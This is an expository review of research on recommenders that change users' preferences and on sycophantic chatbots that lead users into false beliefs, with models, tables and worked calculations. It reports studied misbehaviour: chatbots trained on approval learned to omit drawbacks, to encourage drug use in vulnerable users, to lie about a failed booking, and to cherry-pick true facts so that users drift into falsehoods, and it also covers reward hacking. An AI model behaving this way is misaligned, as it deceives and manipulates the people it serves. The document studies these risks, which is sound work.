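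A longer horizon can also protect the user. Suppose a clickbait video yields an immediate reward of 0.9 but disillusions the viewer, so every later step yields only 0.3. A myopic policy shows the clickbait straight away. A policy that maximises total reward over more than two steps saves it for the last step, when no later reward can be lost. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Planning therefore shifts the user more when the gains from a change come late, and less when the costs come late.

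### Incentives that training can uncover

If the problem is that changing the user brings gains later, an obvious remedy is myopic training, which rewards the system only for the user's next reaction. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this is enough. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* otherwise. A learner that shows the behaviour *pursues* the incentive. Myopic training is supposed to hide the incentive to change users.

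One test is a game in which a player faces its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next round's reward by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −½. As with the user who takes two steps to change, accepting a lower reward now leads to a higher one later. A myopic learner should defect, and simple myopic learners almost always did.

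That changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each was still trained only on its immediate reward. Part of the reason is that selection can happen after several rounds, when earlier cooperation has raised the learners' rewards. But cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it scores well when the learners are compared.

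The same correlation distorted the estimates in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With no weight on future rewards and no selection between learners, 10 of 30 runs still settled on mostly cooperating, though only from a specially chosen starting point. A system trained to maximize only immediate reward can therefore still act as if it values future rewards.

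Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article always raised the user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. With population-based training, its accuracy improved faster than with ordinary training, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Interests also drifted under ordinary training, because the researchers had built drift into the users, so only the difference between the two versions is evidence of a revealed incentive. At accuracies below 60%, however, interests drifted less with population-based training than with ordinary training at the same accuracy, and the overall pattern appeared only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

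A remedy called *context swapping* rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner. In the game, it brought cooperation down to near the level of simple learners in most cases, but it did not noticeably reduce the drift that population-based training caused in the recommender. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to the recommender because users in different copies come to differ from one another and need different recommendations.

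### Profile, polarise, satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that explicitly plans ahead. They say a recommender exploits *user tampering* if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition covers drift that the policy produces because it raises the reward, but not drift that is a side effect. Under this definition, the news site doesn't tamper with its user.

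Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a system that recommends 30 political articles to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Every right-wing article multiplies this user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance cannot exceed 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. Like Hązła and colleagues, they rely on evidence that opposing views can polarise people.

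They trained the system by Q-learning, this time with almost full weight on future clicks (γ = 0.999). For left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which reveal the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. It spent the second half on left-wing articles, which the user was by then more likely to click on. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed centrists what they already liked, but this isn't evidence that the system avoids shifting users, because the simulation has no way of shifting a centrist.

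If we assume that each opposing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking on an article from their own side by 1.1, seven right-wing articles raise the strong-left user's chance from 40% to the ceiling of 75%. Over the whole session, the system then gets about 18 clicks, compared with 12 if it shows only left-wing articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first ten steps, then keeps recommending the source with the most clicks per showing. It earned similar rewards, which they take as evidence that a system could do about as well without tampering. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the alternative also benefits from polarisation, although it isn't designed to cause it. Ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, and with the 10% effect these alone would raise 40% to 53%.

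One possible fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original preferences, which removes the direct gain from changing them. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user became interested in politics on their own, such a system would keep making recommendations based on their original preferences.

### Forecasting the shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that designers forecast how a new policy would change users before releasing it. Their forecasting model takes a user's history, which consists of the *slates* (lists of items) the system showed and the items the user chose, and returns a probability for each preference the user might now hold. A choice rule turns these probabilities into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices in the data. To forecast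 the effect of a new policy, the researchers take a slate from that policy, draw a choice from the model, add both to the history, and repeat.

The researchers have to supply the choice rule themselves, because choice data alone can't show whether a user's preferences have changed or only their way of choosing. In simulations, the forecasts were almost as good as exact calculations from the true rules, even when the supplied choice rule was somewhat wrong.

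In these simulations, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. Users start with preferences near 130° and gradually adopt ones that suit the slates they have come to expect. They also choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others, with a peak in consistency at 80° and a much higher one at 270°. A consistent user more often picks the items they value, so a system gains by moving users to 270°.

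The table gives the total value of the chosen items for four policies trained on the true simulated users: the two compared earlier and two trained with a penalty.

| Policy | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random slates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
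| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy's score depends heavily on which preferences are used to judge it, because an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user who has moved to 270°, but it would have been worth cos 140°, or −0.77, to the same user at 130°. The myopic policy moved users in the same direction, though less far. It is not optimized for their later preferences, but users still adapt to whatever it shows them.

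The penalty relies on *safe shifts*, changes in preferences that the designers trust enough not to flag. Carroll and colleagues use two crude candidates, no change at all and the change that random slates would cause. They measure the distance from a safe shift as

distance = sum over steps of (value of the chosen item by current preferences − its value by safe preferences)

Subtracting both distances, with the weights used, is equivalent to maximising the sum of the three columns in the table. The penalty therefore depends directly on what users consume and only indirectly on what they prefer. If a user's preferences shift but the chosen items would have been worth just as much under their earlier preferences, the distance is zero.

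The long-horizon policy trained on this sum does best on it, as expected, but the penalty lowers its value in the first column from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a loss of about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight, and it puts the policy below even the unpenalised myopic one, at 5.71. The penalty raised the myopic policy's value to 6.20. This can happen because picking the best slate for the next reaction doesn't give the best total when each slate also changes the user.

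A real platform couldn't train on users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with the forecasting model in place of the users. The penalised policy still scored far better on initial preferences, at 5.61 against −1.24. But the model overestimated the sum of the unpenalised policy's three scores, at 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. A designer relying on the model would have ranked the two policies correctly but underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

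Researchers also use learned simulators of users to raise engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) compares recommendation policies by their total reward over ten turns with a simulated user. This kind of total corresponds to the first column of the table, where the policy that moved users furthest from their initial preferences scored highest.

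### How natural is a random feed?

Carroll and colleagues call the changes under random slates "natural preference shifts". In their simulation, these shifts are large. Random slates move users towards 80°, about 50 degrees from where they started and almost opposite where the long-horizon policy takes them. The items are spread evenly around the circle, so the drift comes from the users' update rule and the peak in consistency at 80°.

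Real catalogues aren't evenly spread. A random selection from a video platform would mostly reflect what creators upload most, and in the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, a user who sees random items ends up at the catalogue average. A penalty based on random slates would pull users towards that average, and this pull would not count as influence. The penalty would also apply to changes that users welcome, such as acquiring a taste for difficult music that would rarely appear in a random feed. Carroll and colleagues accept this second drawback because they intend their list of safe shifts to be cautious and incomplete.

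### Whose preferences should count?

The three columns differ because each uses different preferences to score the same choices. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues generalizes this. A *Markov decision process*, the standard model of planning, consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each move. A *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process adds the person's *cognitive state*, meaning any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge what happens. Actions can change the cognitive state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. A single action therefore has one value for each possible cognitive state.

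In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. His original self values each showing at −100, and his converted self values it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the totals for showing conspiracy theories at every step are:

| Preferences that judge every step | 1 step | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 | −500 |
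| Current at each step | −100 | +300 |
| Final | +100 | +500 |

The system should always leave Bob alone if it is judged by his initial preferences, but it should convert him, even if there is only one step, if it is judged by his final ones. If each step is judged by the preferences he has at the time, the answer depends on the horizon, because he objects to the first showing and enjoys all the others. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

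Judging outcomes by a user's initial preferences can give a system a reason to change the user, even though it seems like the safe choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises reward by his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he became.

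Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | How it judges a policy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences held at each step | It pays to make the user easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences held at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | By the preferences held at the start | It can lock these preferences in, or make the user miserable for their sake |
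| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the user would have had if the system did nothing | It can't credit improvements on that path, and can still lead the user away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, which must evolve as they would without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | By the next reaction | It allows clickbait and gives up the benefits of planning |
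| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still lead the user away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable set of preferences must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | A single objecting set can rule out everything else |

They place recommenders trained for long-term engagement closest to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished replies is closer to final reward, because a reply may have influenced the person before they rate it. The 2022 paper's penalised policy combines real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward.

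ParetoUD is the paper's proposal, and "UD" stands for *unambiguously desirable*, the requirement in the table. Among the policies that meet this requirement, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. This allows influence that every version of the person would accept, such as lessons that someone is glad of both as a pupil and later as an expert. For Bob, only doing nothing meets the requirement, because his original self objects to any showing.

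No formula can settle Bob's case, because the same numbers could describe other cases. If Bob disliked exercise but would come to love it after a push from the system, many people would favor his later preferences, although the mathematics would be the same. *Constructive Alignment* also argues that the goal is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count. The framework also needs a definition of "doing nothing", which raises the baseline problem again.

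### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can be trained with users' thumbs up or down as the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they go ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. After training, the chatbot left out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. The chatbot has the same incentive as the system in the two-step example, because it gets higher ratings later by changing what the user does now. The researchers concede that such users are unrealistic.

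Most of the harm in the study did not require the chatbot to plan ahead. In simulated therapy sessions that ended after a single reply, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear it. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, it learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model. Filtering the training data had mixed results. In a booking task where the tool for buying tickets failed, removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about the failure, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

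Williams and colleagues expected longer horizons to increase harm. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, they found no significantly greater harm than in runs of one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, so the result may be due to the training method rather than to a weak incentive to cause harm.

Longer horizons don't reliably protect users of chatbots either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports on a chatbot trained over conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. The reward came from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which replies people prefer. Its scores rose throughout training, while a separate measure of quality improved at first and then declined, much as in training on single replies. Planning helped in the clickbait example because the viewer's disillusion eventually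 lowered the reward, but planning further ahead doesn't help a system avoid harm that never affects the reward model's scores.

Researchers disagree about how much of a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user comes from feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training on a learned reward initially increases agreement if the original model's agreeing replies receive a higher reward on average than its other replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds a preference for agreement only in parts of three datasets of human preferences, and the largest margins are often where agreeing was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, when a model learns to predict text and imitate example answers, and that preference training plays a secondary role.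 If so, changing the reward or the planning horizon would remove only part of the sycophancy.

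## Can an agreeable chatbot lead a rational user to a false belief?

The effect of a chatbot's tendency to agree depends on how the user interprets the agreement. Users who treat each agreeable reply as evidence grow more confident, express that confidence, and receive more agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop to explain *delusional spiralling*, in which people become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. The paper cites almost 300 documented cases. In its model, even a user who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, can become certain of something false.

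### One round of conversation

The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user state is p, the user's belief in the true answer, which starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two answers, chosen at random in proportion to belief. A user with p = 70% voices the falsehood 30% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each favours the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
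3. The bot reports one fact. With probability 1 − π it is impartial and picks one of the two at random. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best confirms the answer the user has just voiced.
4. The user updates p, and the next round begins.

The bot confirms the user's statements one at a time, without planning ahead or favoring either answer. Any lasting false belief is a side effect of these confirmations.

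An unsuspecting user assumes that the bot is always impartial. A fact that favours the falsehood is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is correct, so it multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 1.5. A fact that favours the truth divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds,

odds of the falsehood = 1.5^(replies for the falsehood − replies for the truth)

With a lead of one reply, the user's belief in the falsehood is 60%. It rises to 88% with a lead of five, just under 99% with eleven, and 99.2%, or odds of about 130 to 1, with twelve.

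If the bot is always sycophantic and can make facts up, this model is the click model of Jiang and colleagues in another form. Voicing an answer replaces clicking on an item. The log odds move by a fixed step of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the chance that they move up follows the same sigmoid curve.

### Four kinds of conversation

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user's belief in the falsehood ever reached 99%.

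They compared two bots and two users. The *fabricating* bot can report a fact that it didn't draw. The *truthful* bot must report one of its two facts but can choose the more agreeable one. The *informed* user knows how the bot works but not how often it is sycophantic (π). This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then learns about π and the question at the same time.

| | Unsuspecting user | Informed user |
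|---|---|---|
| Fabricating bot | Spirals are very rare at π = 0, significantly more common from π = 0.1, and reach 50% at π = 1 | Far fewer spirals, significantly above the π = 0 rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5, and falling past 0.6 |
| Truthful bot | Fewer spirals than with the fabricating bot, but significantly more than at π = 0 from π = 0.1 | Fewer spirals than for the unsuspecting user, significantly above the π = 0 rate from π = 0.2 |

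With the fabricating bot at π = 1, the replies contain no information about the world, so an unsuspecting user is equally likely to end up believing either answer. Chandra and colleagues write that the outcome depends on the opinion the user voices first. Under their model's rules, the first opinion matches the final one only about 74% of the time, because a user who is 60% confident in one answer still voices the other in two rounds out of five.

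Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that makes up facts at random instead of agreeing. At every π above zero, unsuspecting users spiralled less often with this bot than with the sycophantic one. Random errors slow the user's learning, but they don't depend on what the user has said, so they don't build on one another.

### Where the tipping point lies

The spiral rate counts both users who cross 99% through bad luck and later recover, and users who stay there because of the loop. A calculation from the paper's rules separates the two groups for the unsuspecting user, though Chandra and colleagues do not carry it out.

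If each reply for the truth counts as +1 and each reply for the falsehood as −1, an impartial reply averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A sycophantic reply from the fabricating bot agrees with whatever the user says, which is the truth with probability p, so it averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The truthful bot can confirm the truth unless both its facts favour the falsehood, which happens 16% of the time, so its reply to a user who voices the truth averages 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. It can confirm the falsehood unless both facts favour the truth, which happens 36% of the time, so its reply to a user who voices the falsehood averages 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives 0.96p − 0.28. The average movement per round is therefore

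fabricating bot: 0.2 · (1 − π) + π · (2p − 1)

truthful bot: 0.2 · (1 − π) + π · (0.96p − 0.28)

For both bots, the average movement is lowest when the user is almost certain of the falsehood. At p = 0 it equals 0.2 − 1.2π for the fabricating bot and 0.2 − 0.48π for the truthful one, so it can be towards the falsehood only if π is above 1/6 or 5/12 respectively. Above these thresholds there is a tipping point, a belief at which the average movement is zero. Users below it tend to move towards the falsehood, and users above it towards the truth.

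The table gives the tipping points and the chance that a user who starts at 50% ever reaches 99% belief in the falsehood. These chances are for unlimited time, so simulations that stop after 100 rounds should give somewhat lower rates.

| π | Tipping point, fabricating bot | Chance of reaching 99% | Tipping point, truthful bot | Chance of reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% | none | 0.8% |
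| 0.2 | 10% | 9% | none | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 47.5% | 44% | 24% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 29% | 15% |

With the fabricating bot at π = 0.5, a user who reaches 99% confidence in the false belief is effectively locked in, with only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of ever returning to 50%. At π = 0.1, the average movement is towards the truth at every level of belief, so a user who crosses 99% is certain to return to 50%. But the return takes about 135 rounds on average, which is longer than the simulated conversation. Counting the users who cross 99% within 100 rounds therefore doesn't show whether they are locked in or only there temporarily.

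The bot that makes up facts at random never creates a tipping point, because its invented facts favour neither side on average and its impartial ones still favour the truth. At π = 0.5, about 9% of its users reach 99% belief in the falsehood, and all of them eventually recover. The sycophantic bot brings 31% of its users to that level of belief.

### Misled by true facts

A truthful bot at π = 1 moves users towards the falsehood only if their belief in the truth is below 29%. A user who starts undecided usually learns the truth, but one who starts at 23% belief in the truth has a 57% chance of reaching 99% belief in the falsehood, without ever hearing a false statement.

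Chandra and colleagues compare the truthful bot to a chatbot that looks up and cites real sources but is still trained for approval. They chose the numbers for their simulations arbitrarily and report that the qualitative results do not depend strongly on them. That is true of the finding that sycophancy makes spirals more common, but whether a truthful bot can lock a user into a false belief depends heavily on two of these numbers.

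The result depends partly on the strength of the evidence. If each fact favours the truth with probability 0.75 instead of 0.6, both facts favour the truth 56% of the time. Even a user who always voices the falsehood then hears more facts against it than for it, so the truthful bot can't lock anyone into the falsehood at any value of π.

The other is the number of facts the bot can choose from. With ten facts, each with the original 0.6 chance of favouring the truth, all ten favour it only 0.6% of the time, so the bot can nearly always find one that supports the falsehood. Its threshold falls from 42% to 17%, almost the same as for a bot that makes things up. On a topic with a large and mixed literature, a ban on false statements therefore gives little protection against a bot that selects facts to please the user.

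### What a warning changes

For an informed user, agreement is weak evidence because a sycophantic bot would have agreed anyway. If π is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the first confirmation from a fabricating bot raises the user's belief in the voiced answer from 50% to only 53%, compared with 60% for an unsuspecting user. A contradiction is as strong evidence for the informed user as for the unsuspecting one, because only an impartial reply can contradict the user.

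As the conversation continues, this user also learns π. Spirals become rarer past π = 0.6 because the user can detect that a bot agrees nearly every time. The user then discounts the replies and stays near 50%, which prevents them from adopting the false belief but also from learning the truth.

The truthful bot is more dangerous to an informed user than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth-telling leaves less statistical evidence than fabrication. The truthful bot's confirmations also deserve more weight, because it can report only real facts. The first confirmation raises the user's belief in the voiced answer to 58%.

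Informed users can spiral only rarely if their picture of the bot is correct. Each reply may raise or lower their odds of the falsehood, but when the falsehood is in fact false, the average change is zero. Odds that start at 1 and keep an average of 1 can reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99. Averaged over all values of π, the informed user's spiral rate therefore can't exceed about 1% for either bot. The unsuspecting user can spiral much more often because this user applies Bayes' rule while wrongly assuming that the bot is impartial. The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title covers both users, but only the unsuspecting user has high spiral rates.

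Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small remaining risk matters, because an extra 0.1% of a billion users would be a million people. They also note that two men in well-known cases, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, yet continued to spiral.

Real people seem to discount agreement less than the informed user does. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people each discuss a conflict from their own life for eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and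 well-being.

The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem slightly less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. No label reliably changed how right participants thought they were or whether they intended to repair the relationship. The confidence intervals still allow a small benefit, a drop of up to 0.2 standard deviations in participants' sense of being right. But if participants reasoned like the informed user, those who trusted the chatbot less should also have discounted its agreement. A judgement about one's own conduct may be harder to discount than a claim about vaccines, and participants felt just as understood by the chatbot when they saw the warnings.

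### How the user starts and what the user says

According to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, the study's biggest caveat is that it models a binary question and an idealised user. The headline's "prove" is too strong, because the results come from simulations.

A more specific problem is that the model starts the user at even odds. Most people would at first think it very unlikely that they live in a false universe, which is what Torres came to believe. A user who starts with 12% belief in the falsehood has only about a 0.06% chance of becoming certain of it, even with a fabricating bot at π = 1. This is because the user voices the falsehood in only 12% of early rounds, and the bot confirms the truth in all the others. The model is therefore better at explaining how a chatbot leads a user to the wrong answer on an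 open question than how it makes an outlandish idea believable.

That conclusion depends on the rule for what the user says. People fascinated by an idea may keep raising it whether or not they believe it. If the user voices the falsehood in every round, the average movement with a fabricating bot is 0.2 − 1.2π at every level of belief. Once π exceeds 1/6, there is no tipping point, and even a sceptical user drifts towards the falsehood. So how often people raise ideas they doubt may matter as much as how often the bot agrees.

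The user also hears only from the bot, and counts each reply as fresh evidence even if it repeats an earlier one. Outside sources would raise both thresholds. If the user gets two impartial facts elsewhere for every reply from the bot, the thresholds triple. The fabricating bot can then lock the user in only if π is above 1/2, and the truthful bot can't do so at all, because its threshold would be 5/4 and π can't exceed 1. This assumes that the user picks outside sources without bias.

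Adding an outside source to the conversation may also help. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains both a user's belief and a contrary claim from a seemingly reliable source, models' answers agree with the source more often than with the user.

The fabricating bot is also unrealistically one-sided, since its sycophantic replies always support the answer the user voiced. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a milder form of sycophancy. Their bot produces the data one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true, including the occasional fact against it. They prove that the average belief across many users then stays exactly where it started, although individual users grow more confident.

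With two hypotheses and a new answer voiced in each round, their rule implies that a user who starts with 60% belief in one answer has a 60% chance of eventually becoming certain of it, whether or not it is true. A user who starts at 12% has a 12% chance, which is 200 times the chance with the fabricating bot. The milder bot is more dangerous to a sceptical user because, unlike the fabricating bot, it doesn't push beliefs towards whichever answer the user already favours.

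Some of the harm may not involve belief. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that models and simulations of sycophancy mostly treat the danger as reinforcing particular beliefs. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out other symptoms that affected people often show, such as withdrawing from friends.

### How sycophantic are current chatbots?

To compare real chatbots with the thresholds, we need to know π. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50 to 70%, citing SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of medical and mathematical questions. At that level, both bots could lock an unsuspecting user in. But as Batista and Griffiths report, SycEval classed 58.2% of cases as sycophantic overall, and only 14.7% were changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one. The larger figure also includes changes from a wrong answer to the right one. Lock-in depends on how often the bot supports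 a false claim, so the smaller figure, which is just below 1/6, may be the better guide. However, that figure is a share of all cases, and would be higher as a share of those in which the model was right at first.

Newer tests pressure models for longer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who never concedes and makes a new argument each turn. They recorded a collapse when the chatbot asserted the user's false claim without conditions. The table shows the share of 100 false factual claims and 100 stereotypes on which each chatbot had collapsed.

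| Chatbot | False claims, 5 turns | False claims, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, so its own results may be biased. The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the chatbot didn't give the correct answer before any pressure.

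These are cumulative rates, while π is a rate per reply. If the chance of collapse were the same in every turn, collapse on 65 to 97% of false claims within 25 turns would mean about 4 to 13% per turn. That is below both thresholds, but it is weak evidence of safety. SPINE doesn't count partial concessions as collapses, and it ends each conversation at the first collapse, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot would have kept agreeing. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, each reply is sycophantic or impartial independently of the last, so a chatbot that keeps agreeing after it first gives in would be more dangerous than its average rate suggests.

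*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept repeating the same falsehood. Seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some alternated unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

A single value of π may not describe even one model, because the model's response can depend on how the user pushes back. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models on moral judgements and compared each reply to pushback with a control without the pushback. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user only mildly questioned the answer, the increase was 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 points for the stated opinion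 and 22 for the mild challenge. Across the models, sensitivity to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to sensitivity to the other.

The effect also depended on how consistent the model's own answers were. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25 points more often overall under the opposing opinion, but 92 points more often on the ten vignettes where its own answers were most divided. In a more realistic version of the loop, π would therefore be highest on questions that are difficult for the chatbot, where its impartial replies would probably also be least informative.

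Findings about sycophancy go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared in newer models, including the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. The tendency to match praise to the user's preference had grown stronger. The collapses in SPINE suggest that a model that resists a single challenge may still give in when challenged twenty times.

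Chatbots look far more sycophantic in the chat logs of people who have already come to harm than in these tests. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. These logs can't provide an average π for other users, but *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds that a model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fits delusional conversations better than one in which the chatbot doesn't influence the user.

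### The echo trap

In the model of Chandra and colleagues, an unsuspecting user never forgets or reconsiders, so nothing limits how certain the user can become. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a pull back towards the user's own resting belief. Their user state x is the logarithm of the odds of the delusional view, so zero means undecided. If the user has no initial leaning, x changes continuously at the rate

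a · x − 2r · sinh(x) − outside evidence + noise

The gain a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. The constant r sets how readily the user reconsiders. The function sinh(x) is close to x near zero but grows exponentially farther from zero, so the pull back is much stronger for a strong conviction than for a weak one.

Near zero, and without outside evidence or noise, x changes at a rate of about (a − 2r) · x. If a is below 2r, the feedback is negative and the user returns to being undecided. If a is above 2r, zero is unstable and two attracting beliefs appear, one on each side. Without noise, even the slightest initial leaning then determines which one the user settles on. Users with a leaning of their own switch to the delusional view at rate r₁ and to the objective view at rate r₂. For them, two attracting beliefs can exist only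 if a² > 4 · r₁ · r₂, though this condition is not sufficient.

The next table shows three cases calculated from the equation with r = 0.5, which puts the threshold at a = 1. The third column shows how strong steady outside evidence must be to remove the delusional resting point. The last column gives a standard estimate of how long noise alone would take to free the user, using the noise settings from some of the paper's plots. One unit of time is roughly how long an undecided user without the chatbot takes to lose 63% of a slight leaning.

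| Gain a | Belief in the delusion at rest | Outside evidence needed | Time to escape by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.33 | about 130 |
| 2.0 | 90% | 0.90 | about 100,000 |
| 2.5 | 93% | 1.63 | over 5 billion |

Ghosh and colleagues describe the trapped convictions as "unshakeable", but at a = 1.5 ordinary noise dislodges them fairly soon. How certain the user feels is also a poor guide to how hard the trap is to escape. Between the first and last rows, belief rises by only 9 percentage points, while the evidence needed for escape grows fivefold. To hold a user at 99% belief, a would have to be almost 11 times the threshold.

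Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that cherry-picking is harder to counter than hallucination depends on how they define the two. Their hallucinating bot supplies outside evidence of a fixed average strength, and in the main comparison that evidence favours the objective view. Their cherry-picking bot's evidence always favours the user's current view and gets stronger as the user's conviction grows, which has the same effect as raising a. Chandra and colleagues find the opposite for unsuspecting users because their fabricating bot invents whatever fact the user would like to hear. The two models also treat informed users differently. Ghosh and colleagues set such a user's liking for flattery to about zero, which removes the gain by assumption, so they can't use their model to test whether awareness is enough.

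One suggested test for sycophancy is for an undecided user to start several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. A chatbot that supplies evidence for opposite conclusions may be following the user's lead.

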